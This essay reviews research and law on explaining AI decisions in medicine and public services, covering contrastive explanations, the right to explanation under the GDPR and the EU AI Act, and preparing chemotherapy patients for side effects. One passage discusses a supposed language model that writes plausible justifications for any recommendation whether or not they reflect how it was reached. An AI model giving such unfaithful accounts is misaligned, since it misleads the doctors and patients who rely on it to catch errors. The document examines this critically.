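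Designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, especially for users who knew little about AI and for less important decisions. One said that users would have to check the results anyway, however good the accuracy figures were. The interviews suggest that a record of accuracy alone leaves many users with questions about the case in front of them. Reliabilists could reply that users ought to care more about accuracy, and the interviews cannot settle whether they should.

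Some of these questions are about the world rather than the system. A designer of a tool for choosing treatments said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". Her team instead copied how a doctor would look for evidence: the tool found papers about similar patients and showed what those papers reported about the treatment. This gives doctors plenty to question, though much of the evidence is about the treatment rather than the software.

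Liao and colleagues note that they learned about users only through designers, all from the same company. They also conducted their interviews before chatbots based on large language models became common. A user can now type any question in the table into a chatbot, but a fluent answer may not describe the system accurately.

### Explanations in the form of questions

Users may not ask any questions, however good the explanation is, so one remedy is to have the system ask questions instead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 participants, who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Participants received either no feedback, an explanation from an AI system that was always correct, or the information behind that system's classification, phrased as a question.

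The questions helped people recognise flawed statements better than either the explanations or no feedback did. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants and adds that the questions made people want to check other sources. In the dosing system, such a question might be "Does last week's kidney result allow the full dose?" The oncologist would have to look at the result to answer it.

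The experiment shows that people can reason better when they are asked a question than when they are given an explanation that contains the answer. It is weaker evidence that questions help people catch an AI system's mistakes, because the system that produced the explanations made none. The improvement was also in judging flawed statements, which could happen if the questions simply made people more suspicious. In that case, people would also reject more good arguments.

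Questioning may also work by broadening what people think about. *Beyond argumentation*, a study of AI-led Socratic dialogue about political issues, found that the dialogues moderated people's views by getting them to consider other perspectives, not by improving their arguments.

### Answering "why not my answer?"

Users who disagree with a system usually want to know what is wrong with their own answer. To explain this, the system needs their answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried predicting it in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the system recommended pilates, but a model trained on other laypeople's choices predicted that most would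 choose resistance training.

The system scored each exercise by adding up how well it matched the person's fitness, goals and preferences, with each feature weighted according to the choices of an exercise expert. To compare two exercises on feature *i*, it calculated

*difference on feature i = wᵢ × (fit of the system's choice − fit of the likely human choice)*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of the feature. A positive difference favours the system's choice, a negative one favours the human choice, and zero means that the feature can be left out. For Natalie, flexibility favoured pilates and muscle building favoured resistance training. GPT-4, a large language model, turned these differences into a short text which said that resistance training might build more muscle but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates and mentioned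 no alternative.

The researchers analysed results from 628 people recruited online. Each did five tasks alone, fourteen with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and made it right about 71 percent of the time. In earlier trials, people without help had been right about 30 percent of the time. The table shows how well each group did alone at the end (adjusted for how well they had done at the start) and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

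| Help during the fourteen tasks | Correct afterwards, without AI | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the AI's recommendation contrasted with a predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, although the two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help (56 and 58 percent). Contrasting the recommendation with participants' actual choices did not teach them significantly more than an ordinary explanation did. It left them feeling less competent and less free in their decisions than the contrast with a predicted choice did.

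The participants took the test immediately after the tasks, so it does not show whether the learning lasted. They were also laypeople, and doctors might learn less about a subject they already know well. People who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking gained more from the contrast with a predicted choice than those who scored low.

### Can an explanation discourage questions?

The results in the last column of the table count against the idea that explanations make people question AI systems. The explanations taught people about exercise, but none of the contrasts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help chose the best exercise only 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people working alone on the same cases.

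The design of the explanations may be partly responsible. They always gave reasons why the AI's choice was better than the alternative. When the AI was wrong, the predicted alternative was also wrong, and usually worse, so a participant who compared the two carefully would still not find the right answer. Earlier studies had found that people who decide first are less likely to accept wrong advice, but Buçinca and colleagues saw no such benefit in the group that decided first. They suspect the benefit disappeared because the explanations were more persuasive when they gave reasons directly against each participant's choice.

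Explanations that present both sides may better help users question an AI system. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a language model's mistaken verdicts when it gave evidence both for and against a claim. Lim and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, although the results depended on the type of explanation and the task.

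Miller has proposed a related approach called evaluative AI. As Buçinca and colleagues describe it, the user forms a provisional decision and the system then critiques it. A later version lets users revise their hypotheses repeatedly and see which evidence supports or conflicts with each. The oncologist could enter four fifths of the dose and see that the patient's age and kidneys support it, but that the spread of her cancer counts against it. She could then enter the full dose and compare. The exercise experiment suggests that a critique can be as hard to resist as a recommendation if it always favours the system's own answer. Evaluative AI is more likely to encourage questions if it also shows the evidence against that answer.

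Lim and colleagues discuss a similar danger in replying to an objection from Muralidharan and colleagues, who imagine a language model that writes plausible justifications for another system's recommendations, whether or not they reflect how that system reached them. If doctors only need reasons to think about, these justifications might seem enough. Lim and colleagues agree that such justifications could sometimes support critical engagement. But they compare a model that can justify any recommendation to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Her patients would learn little from his arguments, because he would argue just as well for her mistakes.

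They acknowledge that a better model might point out when the first system had probably made a mistake. They still see value in knowing how an accurate system actually reached its recommendation, because its reasoning, unlike an invented justification, has a record of correct predictions. This is a good reason to investigate a surprising factor before dismissing it, but a weaker reason to accept that factor in a particular case, since a system with an excellent record reasons in much the same way when it is wrong.

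## How do explanations help people challenge decisions made about them?

Patients, job applicants and defendants usually hear of a decision after someone else has made it, and have to persuade the people who made it to reconsider. They know less about the decision process than those people do, and often can't go elsewhere. An oncologist who doubts a recommended dose, by contrast, can order another test before anyone acts on the recommendation.

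### Explanations as a means of self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to an explanation of decisions made about them. She starts with Josef K., the main character of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. K. could not have obeyed rules he didn't know, and he can't defend himself without knowing what he is accused of.

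K. lacks informed self-advocacy, which in Vredenburgh's account consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to put one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. Agency is the ability to plan ahead to meet those rules, for example by gaining the qualifications for a job. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. People need these abilities most in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid. In 2009, for instance, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

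Different abilities require different explanations. For representation and accountability, people need a normative explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case. For agency, they need a causal explanation of what generally produces the result they want, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Neither explanation describes the steps of a calculation. Agency matters less in medicine than in lending or hiring, because patients can do little to qualify for a diagnosis.

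Vredenburgh argues that most people need an explanation to challenge a decision, not just evidence that it was unfair. Evidence was enough in the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. He never received an explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that some employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one, so she can't challenge that reasoning unless someone explains it to her.

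Vredenburgh accepts that someone who knows the reason for a decision may still need help. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useful only to people who can afford experts. Tailoring every explanation to its recipient would cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a high-level description of the rules and providing free experts, such as the caseworkers who used to tell welfare claimants in Indiana which signature was missing from a form.

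A high-level description of how an algorithm works can be enough to help people challenge its decisions. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing anything more about how the algorithm had handled their own case.

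Some philosophers doubt that this gives people a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get people what they want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

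An audit of outcomes might well have caught the Australian error, which affected many people with irregular work. It is much less likely to catch a mistake in a single file, such as a stranger's income entered under a claimant's name. The claimant would notice that mistake at once if she knew which income the algorithm had used. The case for a right to an explanation therefore depends partly on how common such errors are and what people can do about them. Vredenburgh points out that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process achieves little if they can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

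### What a patient needs in order to contest a diagnosis

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) interpret this as requiring enough information to contest a decision effectively. They identify four aspects of an AI-supported diagnosis that a patient may want to contest.

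| Aspect | Why a patient might object | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Her records may be private, outdated or wrong | Which types of personal data the system used, and their sources |
| Bias | The system may work worse for people like her | What data the engineers trained it on, who labelled the data, and what tests for bias it has undergone |
| Performance | The diagnosis may be wrong | How accurate the system is and how anyone measured this; the key indicators behind her diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a reconsideration |
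| Division of labour | Her doctor may have relied on the system too much or too little | What the system did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible |

A hospital could supply ten of the table's thirteen pieces of information without knowing how the system arrived at this patient's diagnosis, because they concern her records, the system's development and testing, or the people involved. The three exceptions are the key indicators, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsidering. Ploug and Holm reject the much stricter demand that a person should be able to work through every calculation, and conclude that contestability does not require hospitals to give up any accurate system.

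A hospital also doesn't have to give every patient all thirteen items. It must tell her that an AI system gave advice, and be able to supply the rest if she contests the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm think patients should be able to contest a human doctor's diagnosis too, but the list would have to differ because some items, such as training data, don't apply to doctors.

People can have information about a system without being able to use it. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) discusses how a hospital might answer a patient who asks how well a system performs. The hospital could quote accuracy figures and confidence intervals, but most patients would not understand them or know how they should affect the decision. A doctor who understands the system could explain both to her, much like Vredenburgh's free experts.

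Patients seem to want to be able to contest AI decisions. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes focus groups in which participants wanted to be able to dispute or correct an AI recommendation if they thought it was wrong. Some of the women in *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* left contestability off their list of priorities because they thought any screening service should offer it by default.

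### The questions patients are likely to ask

In a later article, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current explanation methods do not answer many of the questions that patients can reasonably ask. In their example, which does not involve AI, a patient asks why her ultrasound scan involved a contrast agent, and the technician explains how the agent reflects sound waves. This answers her question as she put it, but she may have wanted to know whether her doctors suspected cancer or whether the agent had side effects.

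Ploug and Holm distinguish three states of mind that might lead a patient to ask for an explanation of a diagnosis. She may want to be certain before she makes a serious decision, and then she needs to know how accurate the AI system is and why her doctor followed or rejected its advice. She may be surprised because she expected a different diagnosis, perhaps one that a neighbour with the same symptoms received. Then she needs to know why the evidence does not support the diagnosis she expected. Or she may suspect that something is wrong, for example that the company behind the system has a conflict of interest. Ploug and Holm accept that current explanation methods can often partly answer all three concerns. But patients will often need more, such as an account of how the doctor used the system's advice, whose interests the system may serve and whether anyone has tested it for bias.

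Ploug and Holm's argument relies on the claim that most of the methods explain how a system classifies cases in general rather than why it classified this patient as it did. This is too strong, since LIME scores apply to an individual prediction and a counterfactual explanation can address an alternative directly. But their broader point holds, because even a perfect account of the calculation would not reveal who paid for the software or whether the doctor had been trained to use it. They consider these questions likely and reasonable, but did not collect them from patients. They conclude that a suspicious patient needs an effective way to contest the diagnosis, which may include a right to a second opinion.

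### What the public wanted from explanations

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five three-hour workshops that researchers from Google and the market research company Ipsos held with members of the public in late 2019. Two were in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each workshop had 12 participants, chosen to vary in age, income, education and experience with technology.

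The participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and recognising faces for the police. For each task they chose between three systems that were right 75, 85 or 95 percent of the time. The more accurate systems offered less explanation or, in the police example, less opportunity for appeal and outside oversight.

Many of the participants' reasons for wanting explanations match Vredenburgh's. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal", and another added that an explanation might show that there was no reason to appeal. A German participant complained that without an explanation, rejected applicants could not prepare better for their next application. Participants also thought that explanations could expose discrimination in hiring or teach doctors about disease.

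For strokes, participants often put accuracy and speed ahead of explanations. One American, who expected not to understand an explanation of a credit score, preferred the most accurate system as long as they could still appeal and discuss the result with someone. But a system's reputation for accuracy can make its mistakes harder to challenge. Another participant chose the least accurate face recognition system because the police would be less inclined to treat its matches as evidence.

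Some participants wanted to be able to ask a decision-maker for an exception even when the decision was correct under the rules. Woodruff and colleagues call this negotiability, and neither an explanation nor an ordinary appeal provides it. One example was a person whose finances collapse because of medical bills after their child falls out of a tree. An explanation could show that this person's credit score was correct, but they would need someone with the authority to be lenient.

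Sixty people discussing imaginary systems cannot show how common these views are. The researchers also presented accuracy and explanation as a trade-off and exaggerated some of the differences to prompt discussion, so participants may have paid more attention to that trade-off than they would in real life.

### Explanation as a sign of respect

Some participants in the workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues thought that giving an explanation builds goodwill or shows respect, a point legal scholars have also made. The paper reports this in a single sentence without quoting anyone, so it offers little evidence about how much people care about this, or why. The evidence that participants connected respect with human involvement is slightly clearer. Some felt that making a decision with no human involved devalued the person it concerned, and a Finnish participant wanted someone who would explain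 the decision with empathy rather than a machine that says "You're bad".

The argument from respect, or dignity, is that people who make serious decisions about others owe them reasons because those others can understand and judge reasons. The practical argument is that explanations help people win appeals or do better next time. Suppose an authority correctly refuses someone's application, and the applicant could not win an appeal and will never apply again. Of the two arguments, only the one from dignity gives the authority a reason to explain its decision to them.

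The two arguments also favour different kinds of explanation. If the aim is a successful appeal, only the applicant's lawyer may need to understand the explanation. If the aim is respect, the applicant herself should receive an honest reason she can follow, and a short letter or conversation might serve her better than a chart of scores. Vredenburgh's argument is mostly practical, because it depends on what explanations let people do.

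### One refusal explained in two ways

Suppose chemotherapy has left the patient from the cancer example with numb fingers. She asks her local health authority for a nurse to visit her at home, and an official turns her down on the advice of a computer program. The program gives applicants two points for needing help with dressing, one for each hospital admission in the past year, and three for being 75 or older. It subtracts two if another adult lives at the address. Applicants need four points to qualify.

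The woman gets two points for needing help with dressing and two for her admissions, but none for age because she is 74. Her total then drops to two because the records still show her son at her address, although he moved abroad in the spring.

The authority could send her attribution scores showing that the other adult counted most against her, her age counted slightly against her, and the other two facts counted in her favour. Or it could send her the rule. The table compares what she could do with each.

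| What she might contest | With the attribution scores | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The record of her son | She can report the error, but doesn't know whether correcting it would change the result | She can show that correcting it brings her to four points |
| The calculation | She cannot check it | She can add up the points herself |
| The use of her age | She can ask why it counted against her | She can object to a cut-off at 75, and can see that she will qualify on her next birthday anyway |
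| Unequal treatment | She cannot tell whether the program treats similar applicants alike | She can apply the rule to a neighbour who gets the visits |
| Missing facts, such as the stairs to her flat | She may notice that the chart doesn't mention them | She can be sure that they made no difference |

The scores help her most because they lead her to the mistake about her son. With the rule, she can also prove that the mistake mattered. Neither explains why the authority chose 75 as the cut-off or assumed that another adult in the home would help, so she would still lack what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation.

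If the system is opaque, the authority has no short rule to disclose. The authority could offer a simplified version of the system, but the woman might qualify under that version and still be refused by the real one. A counterfactual explanation would be safer. The authority could delete the son from the record, run the program again, and tell her whether that entry had made the difference, even if nobody understood how the program worked.

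### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data face further restrictions. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions and their likely consequences. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which belongs to the preamble and is not binding by itself.

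In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice clarified what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". A court-appointed expert thought she should receive much more, including the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor and other people's scores over twelve months.

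The EU Court of Justice took a position between the two. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the firm has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used. If the firm claims that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. Sending her only a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the headline of its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court gives the purpose of the explanation as enabling people to understand and challenge the decision.

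This is of limited help to patients, because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions and a doctor usually makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. It is unclear whether this would apply to a dose recommendation that an oncologist almost always accepted. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that even where Article 22 applies, nobody has to act on the views a patient expresses, though it treats her right to contest the decision as a separate protection.

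Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions a human makes based on an AI system's output. The person affected can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

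However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that set health insurance prices, and systems that triage emergency patients. It does not list medical devices as such, and most medical AI counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. So the woman could use Article 86 to ask why the authority refused her a nurse, but not to ask why the hospital's system recommended the full dose of chemotherapy.

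Article 13 of the final Act gives patients no right to an explanation. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers", meaning the hospital or other organisation that uses the system, to interpret their output. Ploug and Holm's later article quotes Article 13 as referring to "users", which readers could take to include patients, and adds that most or all healthcare AI would be high-risk.

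It is also uncertain when people can start relying on Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), this law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading the right may already apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and an authority could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the woman cannot count on receiving an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

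## Can explanations prepare patients for the risks of treatment?

A patient will have her first chemotherapy infusion in two weeks. She accepts that she needs the drug but wants to know what it will do to her hands. A good answer would prepare her emotionally for the treatment.

Part of preparing her is giving her accurate expectations. If she knows that her fingers may tingle after the first infusion, the tingling is less likely to make her think something has gone wrong. She also needs time to adjust, since getting used to the idea of sewing less is easier over two weeks than on the morning of the infusion. She needs plans for coping, such as whom to ring if the numbness spreads and which sewing to finish first. Good preparation should also leave her with less to regret if her fingers stay numb, because she will know that she accepted this risk for a reason.

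A patient can be calm without being prepared. If her oncologist says that hardly anyone has trouble with a drug, she might feel less anxious for two weeks, but far more frightened in the third if it then causes side effects. A test of preparation therefore has to follow patients through treatment as well as ask how they feel after the conversation.

### Explaining the drug or explaining the system

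The information the patient wants about her fingers concerns the drug, not the AI system. She would need the same warning about numbness if her oncologist had chosen the dose without a computer.

Explaining the system could still help in some cases. Suppose it also predicts side effects, and puts her chance of lasting numbness at 40 percent when the figure in the leaflet is 20 percent. If the higher figure reflects nerve damage from diabetes, she has a reason to think it applies to her and to plan accordingly. A chart that attributed it to her postcode would give her much less reason to do so.

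An explanation of the reasoning may also help a patient who doubts that she needs treatment, because people don't prepare for something they don't believe will happen. Some writers may mean this when they claim that a physician who can explain a diagnosis can stave off denial. But a doctor can often make the diagnosis believable by showing the patient her scan, without describing how the software classified it.

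Knowing how the system reached its recommendation might also reduce regret. If the patient knows that the system took her kidneys into account and that her oncologist seriously considered a lower dose, she has less reason to suspect later that either was overlooked. This is plausible, but the clinical evidence on preparation is mostly about explaining treatments, not about explaining how a system reached its recommendation.

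### Trials of preparation before surgery

The largest body of evidence comes from surgery. *Psychological preparation and postoperative outcomes for adults undergoing surgery under general anaesthesia* (Powell, Scott and colleagues, 2016) reviews 105 randomised trials with 10,302 adults having planned operations. It was written for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials compared people who received psychological preparation before surgery with people who received standard care or a similar amount of attention. The review covers outcomes in the first month after surgery.

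Two of the techniques give patients information. Procedural information describes what will happen, when and how. It should ease anxiety by reducing uncertainty and keeping patients from worrying about normal parts of hospital care. Sensory information describes what the experience will feel like. A patient who expects pain in a particular place after an operation can recognise it as normal when it comes.

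The table lists the seven techniques, with an example of what each might involve for the chemotherapy patient. The last column gives the difference in negative emotion, such as anxiety, between people who received preparation that included the technique and people in the control groups. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and negative numbers mean less distress in the prepared group. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

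| Technique | Example for the chemotherapy patient | Difference in negative emotion after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural information | How long each infusion takes and what the nurses do | −0.45 (−0.75 to −0.16) |
| Sensory information | What tingling fingers feel like | −0.55 (−0.90 to −0.19) |
| Behavioural instruction | How to check her fingers and whom to ring | −0.22 (−0.46 to 0.02) |
| Cognitive techniques | Thinking about the many people who complete the treatment | −0.20 (−0.52 to 0.12) |
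| Relaxation | Breathing exercises before the infusion | −0.34 (−0.56 to −0.12) |
| Hypnosis | Suggestions of calm from a hypnotist | −0.77 (−1.25 to −0.30) |
| Emotion-focused techniques | Talking about her fear of losing her sewing | −0.24 (−0.55 to 0.07) |

The figures for information are encouraging, but most trials combined several techniques, so the same trial can count towards several rows. No trial tested sensory information alone. In trials that gave only procedural information, the reduction in negative emotion was not statistically significant. The large figure for hypnosis comes from two trials with 72 people in total, and both also taught relaxation.

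Across all techniques, preparation reduced negative emotion by 0.35 standard deviations (0.16 to 0.54) in 31 trials. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prepared patient was less distressed than about 64 percent of unprepared ones, compared with 50 percent if preparation made no difference. Preparation also reduced pain by 0.20 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.35) in 38 trials and shortened hospital stays by about half a day in 36 trials. Powell and colleagues could not combine the results on how quickly people returned to normal activities, because too few trials reported suitable data.

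They rated the evidence for all three effects as low quality, which means further research is likely to change the estimates. The trials' results on negative emotion differed much more than chance would explain, and many trials reported their methods poorly. Participants usually knew whether they had received the preparation, which could have influenced how they rated their mood.

Freeman, Scott and colleagues (2018), in *Component network meta-analysis identifies the most effective components of psychological preparation*, tried to separate the effects of the techniques. They reanalysed 71 of the trials, assuming that the effect of a combination is the sum of the effects of its parts. If one trial tests relaxation and another tests relaxation with procedural information, comparing their results helps to show what the information added. They found that procedural and sensory information were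 the techniques most likely to reduce negative emotion, but the evidence was insufficient to show that either did so by itself. Only relaxation had a clear benefit for pain.

Later research has not removed the uncertainty. *The Impact of Preoperative Patient Education on Postoperative Pain, Opioid Use*, a narrative review, counted 24 studies with psychological outcomes, of which 20 found benefits and 14 found significantly less anxiety after surgery. These counts do not show how large the benefits were. *Pre-admission interventions (prehabilitation) to improve outcome after major elective surgery* covers 16 studies of psychological preparation. It reports that hospital stays were 0.82 days shorter on average, but the confidence interval runs from 1.83 days shorter to 0.19 days longer, and the certainty of the evidence is very low.

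Telling patients what will happen may matter more for their anxiety than telling them about risks. *Association between preprocedural information and anxiety in patients undergoing gastrointestinal endoscopy* describes an observational study of people about to have a camera examination of the digestive tract. Anxiety was 1.61 times as common among those who lacked an explanation of the procedure. It was 1.20 times as common among those who lacked an explanation of the risks, a difference that could be due to chance. The study cannot show that the missing explanation caused the anxiety, because anxious people may be more likely to feel they weren't told enough.

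Overall, this research gives modest support to preparing patients with information. None of the seven techniques consists of explaining how someone decided that the patient should have the operation, so their benefits are not evidence that explaining an AI recommendation would help patients.

### When information makes things worse

Preparation that helps patients on average can still harm some of them. The Cochrane review describes a 1980 trial in which people who were not very afraid of their operation stayed in hospital longer if they received an information pamphlet. In a 1970 trial, preparation shortened the stay of people who tended to cope actively with threats, but not of people who tended to avoid them. These trials are old, and a few such differences among many comparisons could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that the same information does not suit everyone.

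Some studies outside the review found that information upset people. *Cross-cultural adaptation, validity and reliability of the Chinese Version*, a paper on a questionnaire about coping styles, cites a study in which heart surgery patients who received more information were more anxious before and after the operation than patients who received almost none. In another study it cites, women in the waiting room of a breast cancer centre became upset and anxious after researchers gave them information about cancer. Timing can matter a lot in such cases, because a woman waiting to hear whether she has cancer can do little with general facts about the disease and has no time to get used to them.

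A warning might also make the symptom it describes slightly more likely through a nocebo effect, in which a patient feels worse because she expects to. The chemotherapy patient might notice every slight tingle in her fingers once her oncologist has mentioned numbness, and a stronger expectation might produce sensations she would not otherwise have had.

The surgical trials roughly test this worry. If descriptions of unpleasant sensations generally made people feel worse, preparation that included sensory information should have led to more pain. In the Cochrane review, pain was on average 0.22 standard deviations lower with such preparation, although the result is also compatible with no effect. In the reanalysis by Freeman and colleagues, procedural information was associated with slightly more pain, but the estimate was so imprecise that it could equally reflect a small benefit. These results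 make a large average nocebo effect on surgical pain unlikely. They are weak evidence about numbness from chemotherapy, which builds up over months, so a worried patient has much more time to watch for it.

To avoid nocebo effects, a doctor would do better to change how she warns a patient about side effects than to say less about them, because the patient needs this information to decide about the dose and to recognise a serious problem. The doctor could say how many people do not develop lasting numbness and, if this is true of the drug, explain that early tingling often fades. Powell and colleagues describe a similar technique for surgery, in which patients learn to think about how many people do well rather than how many do badly.

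### Patients who would rather not know

These results may be mixed because people differ in how much they want to know. The psychologist Suzanne Miller calls people who look for information about a threat "monitors" and people who prefer to avoid it "blunters". *The Effects of Preference for Information on Consumers’ Online Health Information Search* reports that information tends to make monitors less anxious and blunters more anxious, though it adds that the findings are not conclusive. In one study it cites, people about to have a colonoscopy received information that either suited their coping style or did not. Those who received suitable information became significantly less anxious and spent less time in recovery, while the others stayed as anxious as before.

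The distinction may apply during treatment as well as before it. *A qualitative study on patients’ and health care professionals’ perspectives* describes people who were awake while surgeons implanted a cardiac device. Earlier studies had found that information during an operation reduced anxiety, but it burdened some of these patients and made them more anxious.

Not everyone is clearly a monitor or a blunter. *Preparing patients according to their individual coping style improves patient experience*, a study of MRI patients, notes that the predictions are clearest for people who strongly prefer either to face threats or to avoid them. It is less clear how to prepare someone who tends to do both, or neither. The chemotherapy patient, for example, might want every detail about her hands but not want to hear about her chances of survival.

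*Not All Explanations Are Sought* applies related ideas to AI. It is a position paper with no new data, and its framework comes from the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In this framework, people decide whether to seek information by estimating how it will affect their ability to act, their feelings and their understanding. Each estimate can make them want the information, avoid it or be indifferent to it. The chemotherapy patient may expect that facts about numbness would help her plan but also frighten her. An attribution chart might do neither, and she would then probably ignore it.

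These estimates can be wrong because people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long bad news will affect them (impact bias), and to be too optimistic about their own risks. Both tendencies could lead a patient to skip the part of an explanation about side effects or uncertainty, even though it would help her and upset her less than she expects. The paper describes a similar case, in which someone using an AI assistant for financial planning skips the sections on the assistant's limitations because they would cause anxiety.

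People can also seek too many explanations. In another of the paper's examples, someone repeatedly asks a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, hoping that understanding the prediction will let them change an outcome that is beyond their control. A patient might similarly spend evenings asking a chatbot why a system gave her a poor prognosis. The explanations might make her feel more in control, but they would not improve her chances, and she might be better off using the time to plan for the treatment.

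People misjudge what they want to know, but this does not justify doctors forcing information on them. A doctor cannot easily tell whether a particular patient is misjudging her own reactions. The doctor can ask how much detail the patient wants, start with the facts the patient may have to act on, and offer the rest. A patient having chemotherapy needs to know that she must ring the hospital if she develops a fever, because waiting could be dangerous, but she doesn't need to see a graph of survival rates if she has asked not to. Software that explains treatments could do the same, asking before it shows frightening details and letting the patient return to them another day.

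### What informed consent suggests

Doctors already explain risks before treatment. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, use the history of informed consent in the United States to think about what AI explanations should look like. Before the middle of the twentieth century, doctors there did not always offer patients a choice or tell them about risks. Court decisions, patients' rights movements and changes in medical ethics gradually made consent a legal requirement and a professional norm. The American Medical Association now advises doctors to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives in simple language and to invite questions, and patients can refuse the treatment.

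This guidance supports explaining the treatment before the AI system, because the patient is consenting to chemotherapy, given its risks and alternatives, and not to the system's calculation. Menon and colleagues point out that doctors don't tell patients everything that led to a diagnosis or choice of treatment, but select what will help them take part in their care. Doctors may give a colleague a very different account. Menon and colleagues conclude that developers should consider several targeted explanations for different users instead of one comprehensive explanation. For the chemotherapy patient, a targeted explanation might include that an AI system recommended the full dose, that her oncologist agrees, and what the alternative would mean for her cancer and her fingers.

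Menon and colleagues note that any rule about explanations may lead people to do the bare minimum. A hospital can already get a patient to sign a consent form listing thirty side effects without anyone checking what the patient understood. It could similarly attach an attribution chart to every AI recommendation. In both cases, the hospital could show that it had supplied information even if the patient was not ready for treatment.

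Consent lets the patient choose, while emotional preparation helps her live with what follows. A patient who learns about numbness an hour before the infusion may have enough information to accept or refuse, but no time to get used to the idea or arrange help at home. A patient who has already decided may still benefit from another conversation about how to cope. Preparation is therefore likely to take several conversations, some after the patient has signed the consent form.

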